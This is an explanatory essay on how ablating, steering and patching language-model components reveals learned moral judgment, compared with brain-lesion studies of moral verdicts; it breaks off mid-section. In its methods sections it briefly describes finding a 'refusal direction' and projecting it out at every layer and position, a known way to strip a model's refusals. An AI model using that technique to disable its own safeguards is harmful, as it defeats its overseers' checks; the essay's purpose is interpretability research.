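# What ablating or steering model components reveals about learned moral judgment

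## How parts of a language model are removed or pushed, and how its moral verdicts are measured

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. For the text "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a model may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong", which amounts to a very simple moral verdict. Anyone who has the model's files can run the same text again with one internal part switched off, or with the internal activity pushed in some direction, and check whether "justified" is still more probable than "wrong".

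The example comes from *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026). Experiments like it belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A model might have components specific to moral judgment, or it might judge a theft with the same components it uses to judge a rude remark or a risky shortcut. In the second case, the intervention would disturb those judgments too. What researchers can conclude from a changed verdict depends on exactly what they removed or added and which number they used to measure the verdict.

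### What there is to intervene on

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state (also known as the residual stream), and it revises that list layer by layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 2,048 numbers and there are 16 layers. If h is the hidden state of one token, each layer changes it by addition, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out:

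new h = h + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next word.

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens into the current position. Llama-3.2-1B has 512 attention heads. Without them, the hidden state at "morally" would hold no information about medicine or a child. Neurons, the units of a layer's feed-forward block, work on one position at a time. The outputs of heads and neurons are added together, so a researcher can subtract one output without changing the others in that layer. Every later layer then computes from the altered state.

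A direction is a vector in the space of hidden states that researchers take to represent a property, such as harmfulness. If a direction r has length one, the dot product h·r (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far a hidden state h extends along r. Heads and neurons are part of the model's architecture, but researchers construct directions, and the claim that a particular direction represents harmfulness is a hypothesis.

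Sparse autoencoder features lie somewhere in between. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that researchers train to approximate the hidden states of one layer. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, write the approximation as a sum:

h ≈ f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + b

The vectors d are the features, each f(h) is the strength of one feature on this input, and b is a constant. Most strengths are zero on any one input. Liga and colleagues trained SAEs for Llama-3.2-1B with 16,384 features, of which 64 or 128 are active at a time. The sum never matches h exactly, and experiments on features cannot test the part of h that it misses, called the reconstruction error.

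"Component" will serve for all of these: a head, a neuron, a direction or a feature.

### Removing, reversing, adding and copying

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Suppose a head adds the vector a to the hidden state. Zero ablation deletes it, and mean ablation puts the head's average output over many prompts, ā, in its place:

zero ablation: h' = h − a

mean ablation: h' = h − a + ā

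Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the second slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. An attention head may add nearly the same vector on every prompt, and the later layers adapt to that constant during training. Deleting it then does damage unrelated to the sentence under study.

To ablate an SAE feature, the researcher subtracts only that feature's term, h' = h − f(h)d. Replacing h with the sum of the remaining features would also remove the reconstruction error, and that alone may change the verdict.

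Before anyone can ablate a direction, they have to find one. The usual method is the difference in means. The researcher collects two contrasting sets of prompts, A and B, records the hidden state at the last token of each prompt in some layer, and subtracts the averages:

r₀ = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B)

r = r₀ / |r₀|

The second line scales the result to length one. For a morality direction, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad acts from the average for 48 sentences about good ones. Yu and colleagues compared scenarios about one moral concern, such as care, with scenarios about other concerns or breaches of social convention. The refusal direction, the best-known case, comes from comparing requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share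 on average, but any unintended average difference between them, such as in topic or vocabulary, stays in r. The method also yields a different direction for each layer, so researchers have to choose which layer's direction to use.

With a unit direction in hand, ablation means projecting it out:

h' = h − (h·r)r

The new state has no extent along r at all, since h'·r = h·r − h·r = 0. Cho and colleagues also subtract twice as much, which they call double ablation:

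h' = h − 2(h·r)r

Despite its name, double ablation reverses the component, which is a stronger intervention than removing it. It gives h'·r = −(h·r), so a hidden state that leaned towards "good" now leans equally far towards "bad". The effect also depends on where the operation is applied. Cho and colleagues apply it at every token position of a single layer at a time, so later layers can add the component back. Arditi and colleagues prevent this by projecting their direction out at every layer and every position.

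Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h' = h + αr

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses its direction. How strong a given α is depends on the length of the hidden state being pushed. Liga and colleagues measured a hidden state of length 5.8 at one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, so a step of α = 3 was about half that length. Researchers also push in different places. Yu and colleagues steer only at the final token, while Arditi and colleagues steer at all token positions in one layer.

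In a two-dimensional example, the hidden state is h = (3, 4), the direction is r = (1, 0), and the verdict score is V = 2 × (first number) − (second number), where a positive score means approval. The hidden state extends 3 units along r.

| Operation | Formula | New hidden state | Score V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (3, 4) | 2 | |
| Remove r | h − (h·r)r | (0, 4) | −4 | −6 |
| Reverse r | h − 2(h·r)r | (−3, 4) | −10 | −12 |
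| Steer with α = 1 | h + r | (4, 4) | 4 | +2 |

Removing r turns approval into disapproval, and reversing r changes the score by twice as much. Both changes depend on how much of r the sentence originally had, whereas steering adds 2α to the score of every sentence. In a real model, many non-linear layers lie between the intervention and the answer, so neither rule holds exactly, but the difference between them remains.

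Activation patching works with two prompts instead of a direction. One of the pairs that Liga and colleagues wrote sets "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" against the same phrase with "Mocking". The researcher runs the first sentence and stores the output of every head, then runs the second with one head's output overwritten by the stored one. The effect of that head is the difference it makes to the verdict:

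effect = V(mocking, head's output copied from comforting) − V(mocking)

The procedure then repeats for the next head. Both sentences should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer copying to ablation because it is more precise. Ablating a head removes everything it contributes, including information that the text is English, that it concerns a child and that a moral adjective should follow. The two sentences share all of that, so the copied output changes only what depends on the difference between comforting and mocking. For the same reason, patching does not detect any part of the model that treats the two sentences alike.

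### Four ways of reading off a verdict

The first readout is the next-word preference. Liga and colleagues add up the probabilities of 14 approving words (acceptable, justified, right and so on) and subtract those of 14 disapproving ones:

S = P(approving words) − P(disapproving words)

Their measure for a pair is the gap, S for the better version minus S for the worse. It captures an inclination at one position in a text, before any reasoning or explanation. The prompt has to make evaluative words likely. Llama-3.2-1B gave these words only 2 to 16% of the probability when a phrase ended in a bare "is", but 31 to 63% when two example sentences came first ("A sunny day at the beach is good" and one about a flat tire).

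Other researchers ask the model for ratings and correlate them with people's. Cho and colleagues had models score sentences from −10 (morally wrong) to +10 (morally virtuous) and compared the scores with the average rating from 41 people per sentence. The correlation measures whether the model spaces acts out as people do. A model that scored every act three points lower would have the same correlation, so it doesn't measure overall severity. If the correlation falls, the model's ratings track human ones less closely, but they could have become harsher, milder or just erratic.

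Yu and colleagues use two questionnaires from psychology. The second Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and a 21-item questionnaire covers personal values. They compute an expected rating from the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, so a model that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 4 scores 3.5. These ratings measure agreement with general statements about what matters, which is different from judging a particular act, such as a theft.

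The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model turns down. Arditi and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains at least one stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This rule takes little compute, but it cannot tell a coherent answer from gibberish or a harmful answer from a harmless one, so they add a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Even a perfect refusal rate would measure only what a model does with a request, not whether it judges the request to be wrong.

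These measures can disagree about the same intervention, as the two-dimensional case shows. Suppose a better act has the hidden state (3, 4) and a worse one has (1, 4), with scores of 2 and −2, a gap of 4. Steering with α = 1 raises the scores to 4 and 0. Both verdicts become more favorable, but the gap is still 4, and any correlation with human ratings would be unchanged. Projecting r out sends both acts to (0, 4) and a score of −4, so the gap vanishes. Measuring only the gap would therefore miss the effect of steering, whereas average approval changes under both interventions.

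### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation helps test whether a component is necessary for a verdict, meaning that the verdict fails without it. Steering helps test whether a component is sufficient, meaning that supplying it produces the verdict. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, ablation suggests necessity only on a given distribution of prompts, and steering suggests sufficiency only in a given context. Both operations can also put the network into states that no ordinary text would produce, so their effects need testing across many prompts and against controls.

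Patching can test either claim, depending on which way the outputs are copied. Copying outputs from the run on the worse sentence into the run on the better one shows which are necessary for the original verdict, and copying in the other direction shows which are enough to produce the better verdict.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two imaginary circuits in which a part C depends on two earlier parts, A and B. If C needs both, disabling A breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back while B is still disrupted, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of them, restoring A is enough, but disabling A has no effect because B still works, so A is sufficient but not necessary. In this second case, ablation can make a component that the model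 uses look unused. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts that a study has tested.

Steering has the opposite weakness, because it can change a verdict through a direction that played no part in producing it. A sentence with the hidden state (0, 4) has no extent along r, so removing r leaves its score at −4. Adding 3r still raises the score to 2, which turns disapproval into approval. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that an intervention that changes the output identifies one way to control the behaviour, and that other ways may work equally well. A component is necessary for the verdict on a given input only if that verdict would have been different without it, and successful steering is not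 evidence of that.

Neither claim, even when well supported, shows that a component is specific to moral judgment. An attention head that a model needs to process any English sentence is also necessary for its moral verdicts. Only a comparison with other tasks can show that an effect is specific. Neuropsychologists studying patients with brain lesions worked out the rules for such comparisons before language models existed.

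## What brain lesions have shown about moral judgment, and the rules for reading them

Most of the lesion evidence on moral judgment comes from people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. These patients usually keep their intelligence and can still state the moral rules of their society, but they show little compassion, shame or guilt. Researchers can therefore test whether moral judgments change when these emotions are reduced but knowledge of the rules remains.

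### Verdicts after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people who had acquired prefrontal damage on both sides of the brain as adults. Their IQ scores ranged from 84 to 143, and all six had weak skin responses to emotionally charged pictures. The comparison groups were 12 healthy people and 12 patients with lesions outside the areas thought to matter for emotion.

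Participants answered yes or no to 50 scenarios. Of these, 18 were non-moral, 11 were "impersonal" moral scenarios, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one, and 21 were "personal" moral scenarios, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Ten other volunteers rated the personal acts as more emotional than the impersonal ones (5.9 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Every question asked "Would you do this in order to achieve that?" Participants therefore said what they would do, and never rated an act as right or wrong.

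The groups did not differ significantly on the non-moral or impersonal scenarios. On the personal ones, the odds of a yes were 2.81 times as high for vmPFC patients as for healthy people, and 3.30 times as high as for the other patients. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios by conflict. In eight of them, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost everyone in the comparison groups said no, and so did every vmPFC patient. The difference came entirely from the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people, where the odds of a yes were 4.70 times as high for vmPFC patients as for healthy people. At that ratio, if 40% of healthy people said yes to such an act, about 76% of the vmPFC patients would.

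The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only six patients, and the corrected p-value for that comparison was 0.05, right at the usual threshold. But in each of the 13 scenarios, a larger share of vmPFC patients said yes than in either comparison group.

Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues (2007), in *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, found the same pattern in seven patients. The patients accepted personal violations more readily and more quickly than 12 healthy people did, taking about 9 seconds against 13, according to Dixon's teaching summary *Key Study*. The two groups responded similarly to impersonal and non-moral dilemmas. The study had no comparison group with damage elsewhere in the brain, so on its own it could not tie the shift to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But it makes chance a less likely explanation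 for Koenigs and colleagues' result.

### Verdicts that depend on intent

Researchers can also briefly disrupt a healthy brain with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a magnetic field applied to a small area of the skull creates weak currents that keep nearby cells from firing normally. In *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction*, Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) applied TMS to the right temporoparietal junction (TPJ), an area towards the back of the brain that people use to work out what others believe and intend. In one experiment, eight people received 25 minutes of stimulation before judging a series of acts. In the other, 12 people received half-second bursts while they were judging.

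The clearest effect was on judgments of attempted harm, such as when a woman stirs sugar into a friend's coffee believing it is poison. Participants judged such acts more permissible after stimulation of the TPJ than after stimulation of a control site. They gave less weight to what the woman believed.

Damage to the vmPFC has a similar effect. In another 2010 study led by Young, patients with vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain largely neglected harmful intent and judged by the outcome, and even judged a failed murder attempt permissible. Damage to either of two distant regions can change the same verdict in the same direction, so a changed verdict alone does not identify what the damaged region contributes.

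Samples of eight and 12 are very small, but many similar experiments followed. In *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, Soutschek and Mattes (2025) combined 94 papers on stimulation of the TPJ. Across 381 people, stimulation shifted moral judgments by 0.35 standard deviations, about a third of the normal spread in scores. The effects on tasks with no moral content were about as large, at 0.39 for seeing an object from another person's viewpoint and 0.45 for resisting the urge to imitate someone. This suggests that the TPJ matters for moral judgment because it helps people represent other minds. In *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) point out that results also vary, with stimulation sometimes mainly affecting verdicts on attempted harms and sometimes mainly verdicts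 on accidents.

### The dispute over "utilitarian" answers

Koenigs and colleagues described the patients' extra yes answers as utilitarian because they favor greater total welfare. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose scenarios they had adapted, explains the pattern with a dual-process theory, in which an automatic emotional response leads people to reject harming someone with their own hands, while slower, controlled reasoning lets them add up harms and benefits. On this theory, damage to the vmPFC removes the emotional response, so patients judge by reasoning alone. Koenigs and colleagues similarly concluded that the region is critical for the intuitive, emotional system but not for the conscious, rational one.

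If Greene is right, disrupting controlled reasoning should make utilitarian answers rarer. In *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues (2014) stimulated the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), an area on the upper side of the frontal lobe that Greene associates with such reasoning. Utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas became rarer. According to the review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, this happened when the pulses came 2.5 seconds into the decision. The result needs replication because the experimenters tried four moments and found the effect at only one.

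Other findings fit the theory less well. If vmPFC damage left controlled reasoning intact, deliberate moral judgments should be normal, but *Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is associated with impairments* reports deficits in both deliberate and spontaneous judgments. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), a critique of the theory, argues that the damage in Koenigs's patients involved a frontal area that Greene had held responsible for utilitarian decision-making. If so, the patients should have given fewer utilitarian answers, but they gave more.

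The philosopher Guy Kahane and colleagues object to the label "utilitarian." Utilitarians in the philosophical sense care impartially about everyone's welfare, so they should also be willing to give up their own money or comfort for distant strangers. In surveys Kahane's group published in 2015, people who favored sacrificing one person to save several showed no more impartial concern than others and were more lenient about selfish acts. On this view, people who say yes to pushing the stranger may simply be less disturbed by the thought of harming him. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, a study of people who have trouble identifying their own emotions, explains the vmPFC results the same way. It cites evidence that vmPFC patients have weaker skin responses than normal to personal dilemmas.

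A simple sum shows why the answers to these dilemmas cannot settle the dispute. Suppose that a person says yes whenever V is positive:

V = w × benefit − a × harm

Here w is the person's concern for the greater good and a is the aversion to harming. Suppose the benefit of pushing the stranger is 4 (five people saved, one lost) and the harm is 1. With w = 1 and a = 6, V is −2 and the person refuses. Doubling the concern for the greater good raises V to 2, and halving the aversion to harming raises it to 1, so the person would say yes after either change.

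A scenario where the chooser can help many people by giving up only their own comfort could distinguish a weaker aversion to harming others from a higher w. The aversion wouldn't affect that choice, so only a higher w would make a yes more likely. Dilemmas about sacrificing one person for others don't include such a choice. Greene and Kahane can agree that vmPFC patients have lost much of the aversion, but they disagree about whether a separate utilitarian process then takes over.

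These patients don't lack emotion in every setting, either. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, consider the region's precise function still underspecified. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, favors a broader deficit, in which patients cannot foresee and respond emotionally to the future effects of their actions, or consider information outside their current experience, such as another person's intentions. If that is correct, their moral judgments change because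 of a deficit that is not specific to morality.

### Associations and dissociations

Neuropsychologists have rules for deciding when damage reveals separate mechanisms. If a lesion impairs performance on two tasks, the deficits form an association. The tasks may depend on the same mechanism, or the lesion may have damaged two neighbouring mechanisms. Barrash and colleagues (2022) compared the locations of frontal lesions with the personality changes that followed. They linked vmPFC damage most strongly to emotional and social disturbance. They also linked it, together with damage to the DLPFC, to a "dysexecutive" disturbance, meaning trouble with planning and self-control. These findings do not show whether one lost function causes both problems.

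In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task and spares another. Koenigs and colleagues found one in which damage affected judgments about personal high-conflict dilemmas but not about any of the other scenarios. This pattern can arise when both tasks use the same resource and the impaired task needs more of it, so it doesn't establish that the impaired task has a mechanism of its own.

Suppose plain moral cases and dilemmas both draw on one general capacity for weighing considerations, and a healthy person has 100 units of it. A plain case takes 40 units and a dilemma 80. When a person has fewer units left than a task needs, performance drops in proportion.

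| Units left after damage | Plain cases (need 40) | Dilemmas (need 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 100% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 25% |

A patient with 40 units left judges every plain case normally but fails half of the dilemmas, even though no part of this imaginary mind is dedicated to dilemmas. A test with only plain cases would also miss a loss of up to 60 units.

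Koenigs and colleagues' healthy participants took longer over high-conflict scenarios than low-conflict ones, so the high-conflict scenarios may well have been more demanding. The deficit could also look selective without any dedicated part, because changing one weight in the sum V, a calculation common to all the scenarios, can change the answers to only some of them. When the harm brings a benefit of only 0.5, halving the aversion to 3 still leaves V at −2.5, and the patient says no like everyone else. The same reduced aversion flips the answer to the footbridge dilemma.

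Hans-Lukas Teuber argued in 1955 that specificity requires a double dissociation, in which one kind of damage impairs A and spares B, and another does the reverse. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a well-known example from reading. The patient KT could read all regular and invented words but only 47% of irregular ones, whose spelling does not match their sound. The patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many theorists concluded that the mind has one reading route that applies spelling rules and another that looks up known words. The single resource in the table could never produce such a pair, because performance on dilemmas never exceeds performance on plain cases at any level of damage.

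The psychologist Tim Shallice, whose 1988 book set out the method in detail, identified an exception. Two tasks may depend on one resource in different ways. Suppose performance on A falls steadily as the resource shrinks, while B holds up well at first and then collapses:

| Patient | Units left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 70 | 70% | 95% |
| Severe damage | 30 | 30% | 5% |

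The mildly damaged patient does better on B than on A, and the severely damaged patient does better on A than on B, so they show opposite dissociations. But the mildly damaged patient also outscores the other on both tasks, as we would expect if both tasks relied on a single resource. A convincing double dissociation therefore requires each patient to outperform the other on one of the tasks.

Lesion studies of moral judgment offer few candidates for a double dissociation. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients said yes to high-conflict personal dilemmas less often than healthy people, the opposite of the shift after vmPFC damage. Like vmPFC patients, they answered non-moral scenarios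 normally. The contrast is strong evidence that the hippocampus and the vmPFC contribute differently, but it isn't a double dissociation, because both lesions changed answers to the same dilemmas and spared the same comparison task.

Jeurissen and colleagues came closer when they found that stimulating the DLPFC changed answers to personal dilemmas and stimulating the TPJ changed answers to impersonal ones. Even if this result holds up, it would only separate two processes within moral judgment. To separate moral from non-moral judgment, researchers would need patients who judge moral cases normally but go wrong on equally demanding questions of prudence or manners. None of these studies reports such patients.

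### What the inference assumes

Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions behind such reasoning in 1986. A lesion must alter some parts of the system and leave the rest working as before, without reorganising or creating new mechanisms, so that a patient's behaviour reflects the normal system minus the damaged part. People's minds must also be organised alike, because otherwise a patient's behaviour shows only how that one person's mind was organised.

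Lesions to the vmPFC fit these assumptions loosely. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) caution in a review of vmPFC lesion studies that the vmPFC is not a discrete structure and that lesions and their causes vary from patient to patient. Of the six patients in the 2007 study, four had suffered a burst aneurysm and two had undergone surgery for a tumor.

The age at injury also matters. According to *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability*, a review, injuries early in childhood lead to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning. Two people with vmPFC injuries from before age ten lacked empathy and behaved amorally as young adults, whereas patients injured as adults typically still know moral rules. The vmPFC may therefore be more important for acquiring moral knowledge than for using it later, and lesion studies in adults measure only its role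 in using that knowledge.

In 1994, Martha Farah challenged the "locality assumption" that the undamaged parts go on working as before. One of her examples was a network model of knowledge about living and man-made things, which she had built with James McClelland. Some units represented what a thing looks like and others what it does. Most of the network's information about living things was visual, so removing visual units impaired its knowledge of living things. This looked like damage to a "living things" module, but the network had no such module. The network also lost facts about what living things do, although the units for those facts were intact, because those units had relied on input from the visual ones. In a system with so many connections, damage to one part may impair what another part does.

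Lesion-network mapping takes this possibility into account. For each lesion, researchers use brain scans of healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally correlates with activity at the damaged spot. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) applied the method to 17 people who began committing crimes after a brain lesion. No single region was damaged in all of them, but all the lesions were connected to a common network, which included areas involved in moral judgment, valuing options and understanding other minds. The result concerns criminal behaviour, so the 17 people may still have judged hypothetical crimes normally.

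### Double dissociations without modules

Plaut (1995) made a more radical objection in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. He produced a double dissociation in an artificial network that had no module for either task. Of the two real patients he started from, CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. By the usual reasoning, this pattern would mean that abstract and concrete words have separate mechanisms.

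As Bullinaria describes it, the network converted spelling into meaning and meaning into sound. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with layers of ten hidden units in between. Another ten "clean-up" units exchanged activity with the meaning units and moved their approximate first output closer to the word's exact meaning. Plaut trained the network on 40 words until it produced the right meaning and sound for each.

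The only built-in difference between concrete and abstract words was that concrete words had more features of meaning. These extra features gave the clean-up units more information to use, so concrete words came to depend on clean-up, while abstract words depended more on the direct connections from spelling.

Plaut then removed some of the connections between the letters and the hidden units, which mostly impaired abstract words because clean-up could still repair many of the concrete ones. Removing connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units instead mostly impaired concrete words. Before the damage, the network had used both sets of connections for both kinds of words. Because the removal was random, results varied between runs, and damage to the same set of connections could occasionally produce either deficit.

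Defenders of the method reply that the network did contain two functionally different parts. Bullinaria argues that the two sets of connections contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of words, so opposite dissociations are to be expected, and the only disagreement is over whether to call such parts modules. On this reading, the double dissociation correctly revealed a difference in processing. The mistake would be to name the parts after the tasks, as an "abstract word module" and a "concrete word module", when one maps spelling and the other corrects errors.

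Bullinaria and Nick Chater also examined networks with no such division of labour. In very small ones, a single unit can matter so much that it acts like a module, and random damage produces dissociations in every direction. Only single dissociations remained in networks with many more hidden units than the task requires. In these networks, whatever had been learned first and best survived the most damage, so regular items outlasted irregular ones and frequent items outlasted rare ones.

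But Bullinaria later found that even a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation when irregular items are frequent and regular ones rare. Regularity and frequency then have opposing effects, and which kind of item fails first can depend on the type of damage.

Apparent double dissociations can also come from selecting extreme cases. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) repeatedly damaged a network with a single mechanism and found apparent double dissociations at the two tails of a bell curve. Neurologists are most likely to publish their most striking cases, so a pair of extreme patients may be weak evidence about the system unless the many unremarkable ones are counted as well.

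In 1988, Dunn and Kirsner showed that a double dissociation does not in general imply separate modules, and they proposed a stricter test, the reversed association. According to Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), a reversed association is sufficient to infer that at least two processes underlie the tasks. Dunn and Kirsner continued their argument in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003).

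The argument requires three patients. Suppose the strength x of a single process determines both scores, and each score either always rises or always falls as x increases.

| Patient | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 50% |
| Q | 70% | 30% |
| R | 80% | 60% |

The score on A rises from P to Q, while the score on B falls. One process could explain this if it helped with A and interfered with B. Both scores rise from P to R, which one process could explain if it helped with both tasks. But the same process cannot both interfere with B and help with it, so there must be at least two processes. The pattern does not show what they are, and Plaut's network would count as having two because it has direct connections and a clean-up.

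Chater (2003) concludes that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable way to uncover the structure of the mind, and that each case must be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. In his example, blisters in different places on the hand can keep one athlete from throwing the javelin and another from putting the shot, yet nobody would infer a separate organ for each sport. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) are more optimistic. They built network models of two components of spelling, in which the boundaries between modules blur, and argue that the errors of brain-damaged patients can still help narrow down which models of this kind are correct. To use the errors this way, researchers need an explicit model of the undamaged system so they can predict the effects of each kind of damage.

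## The case that moral content has parts of its own

Neurologists have to study whatever lesions result from disease and accidents, which rarely follow the boundaries of a single mental function. Researchers working on a language model can choose what to remove, so they can look for components that affect judgments about cruelty or betrayal but little else.

Models plausibly develop such components because they learn by predicting text. People write differently about a bully, a cheat and a traitor, and differently again about someone who wears pajamas to the office. A model that represents these differences will predict the next word better than one that doesn't. The view requires only that some components matter more for one moral concern than for others, or more for moral judgments than for judgments about manners. These components need not be sealed-off modules.

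### Five moral concerns, or only harm

Most researchers who look for such components take their categories from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. These psychologists hold that moral judgment draws on several concerns, each of which evolved in response to a different problem of social life. People condemn cruelty out of care, cheating out of fairness, betrayal of their group out of loyalty, disobedience and disrespect out of regard for authority, and degradation and impurity out of concern for sanctity. Some versions of the theory add liberty, which leads people to object to oppression. The psychologists call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

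Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue instead that all these judgments are based on perceived harm. On their theory of dyadic morality, someone who condemns burning a flag sees a victim, perhaps the nation or its soldiers, where others see none. If Schein and Gray are right, an intervention that makes acts seem less harmful should soften every moral verdict. If the foundations are separate, it should soften verdicts on cruelty far more than verdicts on betrayal or desecration.

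Studies of people suggest that moral concerns are distinct but related. Questionnaires usually identify several concerns, but people's scores on them correlate. In one brain-scanning experiment, volunteers rated violations of each moral foundation and, as a control, breaches of mere convention, such as eating cereal with water instead of milk, an example given in PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023). *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns*, a news item from the University of California, Santa Barbara, reports that moral judgments activated different brain regions than judgments about social norms did. Yu and colleagues note in a review of such work that the foundations produce overlapping activity, but researchers can still tell the patterns apart.

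### Five directions in 14 models

Yu and colleagues looked for the five foundations in seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They tested a base version of each model, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions.

To build the directions, they took short scenarios that psychologists had written for each foundation and had GPT-5 mini write more, for a total of about 200 per foundation. In a check, 39 people rated the new scenarios about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). Another 216 scenarios described breaches of social norms. Each foundation's direction is the difference in means between its scenarios and the social-norm ones. The social-norm scenarios are a demanding control because they also describe people breaking norms, in single sentences of similar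 length, so subtracting their mean should largely remove any signal that only indicates a broken norm.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, posts about the foundation lay further along its direction than non-moral posts. Base models have not been trained to give approved answers, so they must have learned these distinctions from ordinary text. This is among the best evidence available for the view that moral content has parts of its own.

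The separation was modest, however. In the median base model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random non-moral post 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For loyalty, the figure was 56%. Both figures also come from whichever layer separated the posts best. Some loss was to be expected, since the directions were derived from tidy one-sentence scenarios rather than from posts.

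The separation already existed in the base models, and instruction training changed it. Training strengthened the care direction in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 standard deviations and weakened all five directions in Qwen2.5-7B. But a distinction that researchers can read from a base model may not affect the model's verdicts. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) tested this with moral framing, such as describing an act in a sympathetic light. It reports that framing was readable in the base version of Gemma-3-4B but had a causal effect on judgments only in the instruction-tuned version.

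The five foundations were also not all distinct in the models. Posts about loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, differing by 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations even at the best layer. In 12 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as splitting roughly into care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. That is more than one moral dimension, but it doesn't match the division into individualizing and binding foundations.

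Yu and colleagues interpret the separation as support for several moral foundations over a single dimension of harm. But they list as a limitation that it remains unclear how these structures map onto the theory of dyadic morality, and this caution seems right. A model has to distinguish a story about a traitor from one about a bully to continue either. Even if it does so perfectly, its judgments of both could still be based on how much harm each character seems to do.

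The same doubt applies to the sparse autoencoder features. For four of the models, the researchers picked the ten features closest to each foundation's direction at each layer they examined. GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated these features most, and people checked the descriptions. Some features were specific, with separate care features for physical suffering and emotional distress. But many others seem to respond to subject matter. One "authority" feature responded to mentions of assistants, as in "assistant professor", a "care" feature to descriptions of low-calorie food, and a "fairness" feature to the quality of scientific studies. Liga and colleagues also found features that respond to the word "morally" itself. The search produced no confident example for loyalty.

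### What steering along a foundation changed

To test whether the directions affect answers, Yu and colleagues steered the models while they rated the statements in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They scaled each step to the layer:

h' = h + ρLr

Here r is the foundation's direction and L is the average length of a hidden state in that layer, so ρ = 0.2 adds a vector a fifth as long as a typical hidden state. They tried seven values from −0.2 to 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the foundation's score S:

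S(ρ) ≈ S(0) + kρ

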